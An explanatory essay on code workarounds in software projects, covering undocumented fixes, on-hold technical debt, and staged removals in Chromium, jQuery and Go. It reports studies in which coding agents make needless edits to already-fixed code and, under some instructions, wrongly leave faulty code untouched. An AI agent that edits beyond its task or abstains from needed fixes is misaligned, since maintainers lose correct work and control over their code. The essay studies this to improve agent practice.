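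Developers explained them very unevenly. SciPy's comment names the faulty versions of NumPy, the library it depends on, and describes the fault. Sunpy's mentions "bugged versions" of a component in another library, without saying which versions. The changed lines in Pyhrf, a program for analysing brain scans, have no comment at all:

```python
labels_image = Image.open(fn)
labels_image = labels_image.convert("L")
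labels = fromimage(labels_image)
```

The middle line converts the image to 8-bit greyscale. The developers added it because SciPy's `fromimage` crashed on images with only one bit per pixel. If an agent deleted the line and tested the code with an ordinary greyscale image, the code would still work. The explanation is in a bug report that these three lines don't mention.

Ding and colleagues don't report how many of the 60 workarounds had a comment naming the cause. Other researchers have counted what comments contain, but they started from comments, so they left out workarounds that have none, like Pyhrf's.

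Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Build Systems*, studied 500 comments in the build files of 291 projects. In each comment, a developer admitted to technical debt, a shortcut that somebody will have to deal with later. Limitations in tools or libraries caused half of the shortcuts, and 22% of the comments explained the reason for a workaround.

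The researchers first classified each comment on its own, then checked the classification against the surrounding code, the project's history and any linked records. This changed 41 of the 500 classifications, so a comment alone was usually enough to assign a broad category. But an agent needs to know much more than the category before it deletes anything. For example, one comment read only "Fix Eclipse Maven integration". The researchers learned from a longer comment nearby and a linked page that users of the programming tool Eclipse would see errors without the code.

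TODO comments, which mark unfinished work, are often poor. *What Makes a Good TODO Comment?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) classified 46.7% of 2,863 TODO comments in popular Java projects as low quality, for example because they were ambiguous or lacked information. This suggests that an agent will often find a comment and still not know what its author meant. Most TODO comments have nothing to do with workarounds, though, so the share of workarounds with a bad explanation may differ.

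### Comments that wait for a fix elsewhere

Some comments give a condition for removing the code. In Apache Camel, a developer wrote that some copied code could be removed if the developers of Spring, another project, fixed a certain bug or changed a certain method. *Wait For It* (Maipradit, Treude and colleagues, 2019) calls this "on-hold" technical debt, because the developer is waiting for something to happen elsewhere. In 15 Java projects, the study found such a condition in 293 of 5,529 comments in which developers admitted to technical debt, or about 5%. Many of the other comments were about missing features or untidy code and needed no condition, but an agent can't count on finding one.

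Maipradit, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt*, measured how long these comments stay after the awaited fix. They read 1,530 comments that referred to a bug report or similar record in ten Java projects, and classed 133 as on hold. Developers had already removed 93 of these:

- 54 before the report was resolved
- 30 afterwards
- 9 although the report was still open or the developers had decided not to fix the problem

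About half of the 30 comments were removed on the day of the fix, but four (13%) stayed for more than a year. Of the 40 comments still in the code, ten described waiting for something that had already happened.

These delays are probably shorter than those for bugs in other people's software. Most of the reports were in the project's own tracker, so the developer who fixed the bug could delete the workaround at the same time. Safari's developers don't remove workarounds from booking sites when they fix a bug in the browser.

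A project can also have good reason to keep a workaround after the upstream bug is fixed. Ding and colleagues point out that users often keep old versions of a library. NumPy's developers fixed the fault that affected SciPy, but SciPy kept its workaround because it still supported versions of NumPy without the fix. An agent that finds the upstream bug report closed still has to check which versions of the library the project supports.

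A closed report doesn't even prove there was a fix. Flink's developers eventually marked the report about old classes as resolved, but Yan and colleagues found no related change in Flink's code, and Beam was still clearing its cache.

In *FixMe*, Phaithoon, Wongnil and colleagues (2021) built a program that finds on-hold comments on GitHub and notifies developers when the report a comment mentions is resolved. The program relies on comments that refer to a report, so it would not find Pyhrf's conversion.

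### Agents that edit code needing no change

An agent that learns the code is right may still change it. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with a real bug report, and applied the correct fix before the agent started. The right response was to leave the program alone, though agents could edit tests, comments and documentation without penalty.

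In tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases, even though they had a working test environment and the latest commit in the project's history was the fix itself.

Instructions made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models changed the program needlessly:

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
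|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and make no changes if it is gone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

With either of the last two instructions, Sonnet detected in about 80% of runs that the bug was already fixed. It left the code unchanged much more often when the instruction also made clear that changing nothing was acceptable. More thinking time made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 mini.

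The most successful instruction also made agents more likely to leave faulty code alone. In another test, Gloaguen and colleagues put a wrong or incomplete fix in the code, so the agent did need to act. Sonnet wrongly left the program alone in 71% of these cases when it had only the bug report, and in 81% when it also had permission to leave the code unchanged. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figure rose from 77% to 94%. The agents seem to have had trouble telling good fixes from bad ones, so the instruction made them more cautious about changing either.

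This experiment tests whether an agent will abstain when a bug report is out of date, not whether it recognises a workaround. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tasks, an agent can succeed by running the program and seeing that the bug has gone, without knowing why any line is there. Running the program can mislead an agent about a workaround, as it would with `parseDay` on a server set to UTC. Most real tasks also require some edits, so the agent has to decide which lines to change and which to leave alone.

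### Whether records change what agents do

In the same experiment, Sonnet had checked the project's history in 64% of the runs where it correctly made no change, but in only 31% of those where it edited needlessly. Checking may not have caused the better result, because Sonnet may also have been more careful in other ways in the runs where it checked. Another model sorted the runs, and its judgments sometimes differed from people's.

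When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the commit history and left the agent to set up its own test environment, Sonnet's needless edits rose from 35% to 50% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 39.5% to 47.5%. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the missing history. The history was also unusually helpful here because the most recent commit was the answer, whereas the reason for an old workaround may lie thousands of commits back.

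In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made cleaner and messier versions of six projects and had Claude Code attempt 33 tasks on both, for a total of 660 runs. Claude Code passed the hidden tests equally often on both versions, but on the cleaner code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and went back 34% less often to files it had already edited.

This might encourage a team to have an agent clean up an old project, but the experiment gives little assurance that doing so is safe for workarounds. Trivedi and Schmitt treated two versions as equivalent if they passed essentially the same tests, and agents had produced the cleaner versions of three projects partly by removing code that looked dead. A workaround without a test could have disappeared at that stage. (Both researchers work for SonarSource, whose product they used to measure cleanliness.)

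However, their method would work well for counting how many workarounds survive with and without explanatory comments. Testing agents on another copy of each project, with the explanations only in the commit history, would show how often they look there.

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md can change what agents edit. Codex CLI sometimes rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file. If such a file listed known workarounds, the agent would see them before it opened the code. But the agent may follow the list even where it is wrong, and a list of every odd line in a large project would be too long to be useful. The file is probably best kept for facts that apply across the whole project, such as which browsers it supports and whether outsiders use its functions.

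### Two comments on the same line

Suppose the developer who put the slashes in `parseDay` had left this comment:

```js
// Safari fix
```

Now suppose he had written this one instead. The version number and names are invented:

```js
// Keep the slashes. They do two jobs:
// 1. Safari 13 and older can't read "2026-03-01 10:00:00", which some
//    hotels send us. Not needed once we drop Safari 13.
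// 2. Slashes give midnight local time, hyphens give midnight UTC. With
//    hyphens, guests in New York see the day before. No end date.
// Used by: booking page, hotel import, public package "booking-dates".
// Test: "1 March stays 1 March in New York" (parseDay.test.js).
```

An agent could make quite different decisions from them:

| Task | With the short comment | With the long comment |
|---|---|---|
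| Add a check for empty text | Probably leave the slashes | Leave the slashes |
| Drop support for Safari 13 | Remove the slashes, which moves New York bookings back a day | Delete reason 1 and keep the slashes |
| Replace the slashes with clearer code | Guess what the new code has to do | Write code that gives local midnight, then run the named test |
| Change what the function returns | Check callers in the repository and miss the package's users | Find out who uses the package first |

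The short comment keeps an agent from mistaking the slashes for clutter, but it doesn't indicate their second effect. The comment on the kernel's empty assembly statement had the same weakness.

A developer can write the long comment only if he knows about both effects, and the one who added the slashes may have been thinking only of Safari. In that case he could still record the browser, the version and the string that failed, and say that he hadn't checked for other effects. An agent that adds a workaround can do the same with almost no effort, because it has just seen the fault and may still have the error message.

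Few developers would want seven lines of comment for each line of code throughout a file. Most of the comment could go in a bug report, with a link and a one-line warning beside the code. The warning should mention the time zone, though, since an agent working offline can't open the link.

### Records that go wrong or disappear

Comments go stale because nothing forces a developer to update them when the code changes. Maipradit and colleagues found a comment in Apache Hadoop saying that a function's return type would change once a certain task was finished. The comment was still there after the task was finished and the type had changed. This one was harmless, but if the long comment on `parseDay` still listed Safari 13 several years after the site had dropped it, an agent might keep preserving compatibility with a browser that no guest could use.

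An agent can check some parts of a comment more easily than others. It can look up the supported browsers in the project's settings and run the named test in the New York time zone. If the test fails without the slashes, at least one stated reason still holds, however old the comment is. It is harder for the agent to check whether hotels still send dates in the old format, because that depends on other companies' systems.

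Developers often delete a comment without fixing the problem it describes. Maipradit and colleagues (2019) sampled commits that removed comments about technical debt and found that 58% hadn't fixed the debt, and that the surrounding code was often removed too. One comment in Camel explained that Windows sometimes fails to delete a file, so the program might have to try several times. A developer deleted the comment and the surrounding code in one commit. The researchers suspect that developers sometimes replace code that needs explaining with simpler code, but they didn't test this or check whether Windows users had trouble afterwards.

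These figures are for people, and agents may delete comments more or less often. Gloaguen and colleagues ignored changes to comments, so their results don't show which. They would have counted an agent that deleted the explanation of a workaround but kept the code as making no change, although the next agent would have had less information about why the code was there. A reviewer should treat the removal of such a comment as a change to the program's safeguards, even when the code stays the same.

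A rewrite leaves the old code's commit messages behind. Before starting one, a team could have an agent search the history for the reasons behind odd lines and record them in comments or tests. Tests are the better place if they still work when the programming language changes, as Bun's do. A test name such as "1 March stays 1 March in New York" also preserves part of the reason after everyone has forgotten about the slashes.

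### When to ask a person

An agent doesn't need to ask about every odd line. It can leave a line alone if the task doesn't require changing it. If the task does require a change, and a comment or test gives a reason the agent can check, it can usually continue without help. It should ask when it has searched everywhere it can and found no reason, when the records disagree, or when the answer depends on something outside the project, such as what format the hotels send.

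The agent should ask a question that makes the developer think about what the line is for. "Can I remove the slashes?" is easy to answer with a quick yes, as Roeckx's question about OpenSSL was. A better question would be: "Without the slashes, this date becomes midnight UTC instead of local midnight. I found no test or commit that explains them. Does anybody west of London use this page?" The developer probably knows where his guests live, so he could answer this even if he never knew why the slashes were there.

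Some agents work through bug reports with nobody available to answer questions. They can leave the code in place and ask about it in the pull request, where a reviewer will see the question.

When somebody explains why the code is there, the agent should write the reason next to the code or in a test. Otherwise the reason stays in a conversation that the next agent won't see, and the developer may have left by the time that agent asks. If nobody knows, the agent should also record that, with the date and a list of what it searched. A later agent can then continue the search, perhaps with access to a bug tracker that the earlier one couldn't open.

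## When a workaround can safely be removed

Well-run projects remove old behaviour regularly. Between April 2013 and March 2017, developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, considered more than 200 proposals for changes that would deliberately break something and approved some plan for about 85% of them (Byers, 2017, *Blink principles of web compatibility*).

A developer can usually remove a compatibility workaround once the outside fault it copes with has gone. If no browser that a site supports has the fault, code that only copes with it does nothing useful. Bug-for-bug behaviour doesn't depend on an outside fault, so the developer needs to know whether anyone still relies on it. The date library's maintainers could correct the length of June at any time, but they first need to check whether payroll programs still subtract a day.

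A workaround isn't always safe to remove once the fault is gone, because people can come to rely on its side effects, as guests in New York do with the slashes in `parseDay`.

### Version guards

A version guard confines a workaround to the releases that need it. Suppose the developers of Pyhrf, the brain-scan program, had guarded their greyscale conversion like this (the version number is invented):

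```python
# SciPy before 0.12 crashes on 1-bit images
if scipy_version < (0, 12):
    labels_image = labels_image.convert("L")
```

Anyone with SciPy 0.12 or later now runs Pyhrf without the conversion, so the developers will probably hear about it if something else needed that line. Once Pyhrf requires SciPy 0.12 or later, the condition can never be true, so deleting the code won't change what the program does. An agent can check this by comparing the minimum SciPy version Pyhrf requires with the version in the condition.

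A version guard switches a workaround off at the right time only if developers have diagnosed the underlying bug correctly. The Linux kernel's developers found this when their `asm goto` guard switched the workaround off too early. A guard also needs a version number to test, and a web service such as Typekit may not publish one.

Some projects test for the bug itself. jQuery, a JavaScript library that hides differences between browsers, runs small checks on the visitor's browser and adjusts its behaviour to the results. Such a workaround can stop applying when the browser's developers fix the bug, even if nobody recorded which version had the fix. But the checks can be wrong, and jQuery 3.8.0 fixes some that went wrong on zoomed pages and in frames that start out hidden.

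A guard can also check the age of the program that relies on the old behaviour. When Chromium's developers expect a change to break Android apps, they may keep the old behaviour for each app until its developer rebuilds it for a newer version of Android. This approach suits bug-for-bug behaviour, and glibc's two labels for `memcpy` work similarly.

### Support lists and jQuery 4

A project's published list of supported browsers determines which browser faults it still needs to work around. jQuery 4.0.0, the library's first major release in almost ten years, dropped support for Internet Explorer 10 and older, the original version of Edge and old Android browsers. According to AlternativeTo's *jQuery 4.0 trims legacy code, drops deprecated APIs, migrates to ES modules*, it also dropped Firefox versions older than the last two, except for the extended support release. Techzine's *jQuery 4.0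 available* says the developers had wanted to make the release's breaking changes for years but couldn't in a minor release.

A project can drop support for a browser that people still use. According to heise's *jQuery 4.0 Released*, people who still need the old browsers have to stay on jQuery 3. The developers now plan to give that branch only critical fixes.

jQuery 4.1.0 compares documents with JavaScript's loose operator, `==`, which many style guides discourage, instead of the strict one, `===`. jQuery's developers replaced the last strict comparisons of documents because these sometimes raise an error in Internet Explorer and the original Edge. An agent tidying the file might change them back. jQuery no longer supports the original Edge, but it will support Internet Explorer 11 until version 5.0, so the loose comparisons have to stay until then. Version 4.1.0 also adds a workaround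 for a bug in Safari 27.

Large downstream users may need a long time to adapt to a removal. WordPress includes its own copy of jQuery. A jQuery developer told the WordPress maintainers that before upgrading jQuery, they would have to remove version 3 of jQuery Migrate, an add-on that helps older code run on newer versions of the library. Atlassian's *jquery 4 upgrade* guide offers add-on developers a tool that searches their code for likely problems, and they can also switch off individual compatibility patches to see what breaks.

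### Chromium's usage counters

Chrome normally updates itself, so most of its users can't stay on an old version the way jQuery's users can. Chromium's developers therefore try to measure how many pages removing a feature would affect. They add a counter to the feature, and copies of Chrome that send usage statistics report whether a page used it. The counter takes five to nine weeks to reach Chrome's ordinary users.

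Byers's rule of thumb is that use on 0.1% of page visits is large, 0.001% is small but not trivial, and anything below about 0.00001% is generally trivial. He warns that even a small percentage can affect many people. At 771 billion page views a month, an old figure for Chrome, a change that broke 0.0001% of them would break 771,000 page views a month, or about one every three seconds.

His examples show how poorly usage predicts trouble:

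| Feature | Measured use | What happened on removal |
|---|---|---|
| Opening `data:` addresses as whole pages | 0.05% of navigations | Removed because phishing attacks used them |
| `showModalDialog`, a window that makes the page wait | Under 0.006% of page views | A lot of pain, especially inside companies |
| `SVGPathSeg`, a way to edit drawings | About 0.001% | Many complaints, which a replacement script reduced |
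| Page contents fetched over FTP, an old protocol | 0.0003% | No reported complaints |
| `filesystem:` addresses in frames | 0.0000008% | Severe failures in public kiosks, so developers partly restored it |

Chromium's *Launching Features* guide warns that no usage threshold is necessarily safe. Companies often turn usage statistics off, and China blocks the servers that collect them. Developers can also search the HTTP Archive, a regular crawl of popular websites, but Chromium's *Web compat analysis tools* page cautions that it covers only home pages and what happens while they load. After one such search, adding an object called `Report` to every page appeared safe. But a popular business application relied on that name not existing, and Chromium's developers had to issue an emergency release.

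The developers have become more cautious over time. In *Criteria for deprecation vs. removal*, Jägenstedt (2014) described a limit of about 0.03% for starting to retire a feature. By 2025 the typical limit was 0.001%. In *rethinking our removal policy*, Vafai (2014) argued that counters understate the harm from removing old, widely available features, because many old pages depend on them.

Usage data can also help developers limit bug-for-bug behaviour to the people who need it. Chromium's developers wanted to fix a bug in `scrollTop`, which reports how far a visitor has scrolled, but the fix broke a script that 0.3% of the top 500,000 sites used. They eventually added a workaround for that script and fixed the bug for everyone else. The workaround took effect on about 0.03% of page visits.

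Chromium's developers remove a feature in a set order of steps, and a coding agent that deletes a workaround in one edit skips all but the last. The developers first measure how widely the feature is used, coordinate with the makers of other browser engines and publish a plan, which three of the people responsible for Chromium's web features must approve. They warn website owners, usually for at least one release, then switch the feature off but keep its code. If a month or two passes without serious trouble, they delete the code.

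### The removal of XSLT

XSLT is a language from 1999 that turns XML, a format for structured data, into a readable web page. *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Freed, 2025) proposed removing XSLT from Chromium even though about 0.05% of page loads used its main programming interface, 50 times the usual limit for removing a feature. Chromium relied on libxslt, an old C library that had no maintainer for about six months of 2025 and had been the source of several serious security flaws.

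Freed found that about a quarter of the affected sites looked broken without XSLT. A replacement script repaired 82% of these, leaving about 4.5% of the affected sites broken. If page loads break in the same proportion as sites, removal would break 0.0125% of all loads, or about 0.002% if every site owner installed the script. Both figures exceed the usual limit. Freed's case for removal was that the security risk fell on every user of the browser, including people who never open a page with XSLT.

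The approvers supported the plan but asked him to switch XSLT off in test versions as soon as possible, to find breakage that the counters had missed. The makers of the other main browser engines also wanted XSLT removed. *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* (2025) points out that the Chrome team receives only a tiny part of Google's money, in response to the complaint that the company could easily afford the upkeep.

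Chrome 158 dropped XSLT on 17 November 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Your WordPress Sitemap Isn't Broken* explains that many WordPress sites had used XSLT to display their sitemaps, which list a site's pages for search engines. After the change, people who opened those sitemaps saw raw XML. Search engines had never used the XSLT, so rankings didn't suffer. Under Freed's plan, companies and sites that need more time can keep XSLT until August 2027.

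### Go's GODEBUG settings

Go's compatibility promise allows bug fixes that break programs, but its developers usually provide a way back. A GODEBUG setting restores one piece of old behaviour for one program. For example, `panic` stops a Go program with an error value, and since Go 1.21 it has been a mistake to give it the empty value `nil`. A program that depends on the old behaviour can ask for it in `go.mod`, its configuration file:

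```
go 1.27

godebug (
    panicnil=1
)
```

Many old programs don't need the extra lines. If `go.mod` names Go 1.20, a newer version of Go builds the program with defaults as close as possible to those of 1.20 (Go's documentation describes the exceptions). The version line therefore preserves many old behaviours. An agent that updates `go 1.20` to `go 1.27` during a clean-up, perhaps because the number looks out of date, switches the program to several years of new defaults.

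Most compatibility settings have a counter that the program's owner can read. The counter rises only when the program behaves in the old way, not when someone turns the setting on. If it stays at zero through a month of normal use, the program can probably do without the setting, though a task that runs once a year could still need it.

Go's developers keep each compatibility setting for at least two years, and some indefinitely. They removed seven in version 1.27, which came out in August (Go, 2026). They had little experience with removing settings. Earlier, they had introduced a setting called `tlskyber` in Go 1.23 and removed it in 1.24. Some programs then failed to build, even though they set `tlskyber` to the behaviour that the new version used by default. The developers concluded that they should have kept the name and ignored its value.

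Go 1.27 handles this better. It accepts a retired setting if the program sets it to its final default, and the build fails if the program selects the old behaviour. The developers also planned to announce removals one release ahead. The original proposal included `x509negativeserial`, which allows certain malformed security certificates, with a note that removing it might leave some people without a workaround. That setting isn't among the seven that were retired.

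The date library's maintainers could do something similar for June. The library would return 30 by default, and the payroll program could opt in to 31 until its programmer removes the subtraction.

Sometimes developers know who relies on a detail. A comment in Go's encryption code names outside packages that use a supposedly internal list and ends with the instruction "Do not remove or change the type signature." An agent can check whether those packages still use the list, though there may be others that the comment doesn't name.

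### Comparing the costs

Removal pays when the yearly cost of keeping the code is greater than the expected yearly harm from removing it. The expected harm is the chance that somebody depends on the code multiplied by the damage if somebody does. Suppose a workaround costs $400 a year in developers' time, and removing it would do $20,000 of damage a year if anyone needs it. With these invented numbers, the answer depends on the chance:

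| Chance that somebody depends on it | Expected yearly harm | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $100 | Remove it |
| 2% | $400 | No difference |
| 10% | $2,000 | Keep it |

A developer could hardly tell whether an unexplained line has a 0.5% or a 10% chance of still being needed, so the formula often can't determine whether to remove it. It can still show whether investigating is worthwhile. If the chance is 10%, keeping the line costs $400 a year, and an agent could find out for certain for $50, the maintainer who investigates would expect to pay $50 plus 10% of $400, or $90, in the first year instead of $400.

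Agents may also make maintenance cheaper. If they cut the yearly cost to $40, removal pays only when the chance is below 0.2%, and the workaround in the top row becomes worth keeping. Cheaper maintenance is therefore a reason to keep more old code.

Agents could make removal worthwhile in more cases if they also made it cheaper for downstream users to adapt. If the damage fell from $20,000 to $2,000, the break-even chance for removal would return to 2%. But only people who can change their software would benefit, and Byers notes that a substantial part of the web has no maintainer and will effectively never change.

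### Security faults

A security fault adds to the cost of keeping the code. Suppose the workaround also has a 1% yearly chance of allowing an attack that would cost $500,000. This raises the expected cost of keeping it from $400 to $5,400, so removal is cheaper unless the chance that somebody depends on the code is above 27%. The cost of real attacks is harder to estimate, but the example shows why Chromium's developers accepted more breakage for XSLT than they normally would.

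This argument holds only if the code has an actual weakness; a feeling that old code is dangerous isn't enough. An attacker can't exploit the slashes in `parseDay`. Removal can also create a security fault, as it did in Debian's copy of OpenSSL.

Even when the weakness is real, developers can sometimes keep the behaviour and replace the code behind it. Chrome for Developers' *Chrome 153* announced a new XML parser in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Chromium's developers had dropped an experimental decoder for the JPEG XL image format in version 110, partly because of the work needed to maintain it. Chrome 155 restored support for the format with a decoder in Rust, according to Root.cz's *Chrome 155 přichází se zapnutou podporou formátu JPEG XL*. If agents make such rewrites easier, fewer old features may have to be removed for security reasons, provided the rewrites preserve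 the quirks. However, when somebody asked whether a Rust version could bring XSLT back, Freed replied that there was no such plan.

Go's developers apply security changes to every program, regardless of the Go version in its `go.mod`, but often include a setting to turn them off. For example, they limited the number of parameters in a web address to 10,000 to prevent attacks that overload a server. They also added this limit to updates for two older releases. Programs that need more parameters can turn the limit off with `urlmaxqueryparams=0`.

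### What an agent can settle alone

| Method | What an agent can check | What needs usage data | What the maintainer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version guard | Whether every supported version has the fix | Whether anyone relies on a side effect | The oldest version to support |
| Support list | Which workarounds serve only dropped browsers | How many visitors use each browser | Which browsers to drop, and when |
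| Usage counter | Whether the project's own code uses the feature | How many outside users would notice | How much breakage is acceptable |
| Setting that restores old behaviour | Whether a program asks for it, and whether tests pass without it | Whether the old behaviour still occurs in real use | How long to keep the setting |

An agent shouldn't make the maintainer's decisions by editing the files that record them. Raising the oldest supported version of a library from 4 to 5 can make dozens of workarounds look removable, and deleting them will then match the project's stated policy. A change to a support list or to the version in `go.mod` should therefore have its own pull request.

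Usage data takes weeks to arrive, usually long after an agent has finished its task. The agent can still prepare the removal by adding a counter, a warning and a switch that turns the old behaviour off. Once the data arrives, the maintainer can choose a removal date, and another agent can delete the code.

Small projects rarely have anything like Chromium's counters. If the booking site's developer wants to rename `parseDay` in his public package, he can see from download figures how often people install the package, but not whether they call that function. His agent can test public projects that call it, as Rust's developers do with Crater, but not private ones. The safest course is to keep `parseDay` as a compatibility shim that prints a warning, and remove it in the next major version, when users expect breaking changes.
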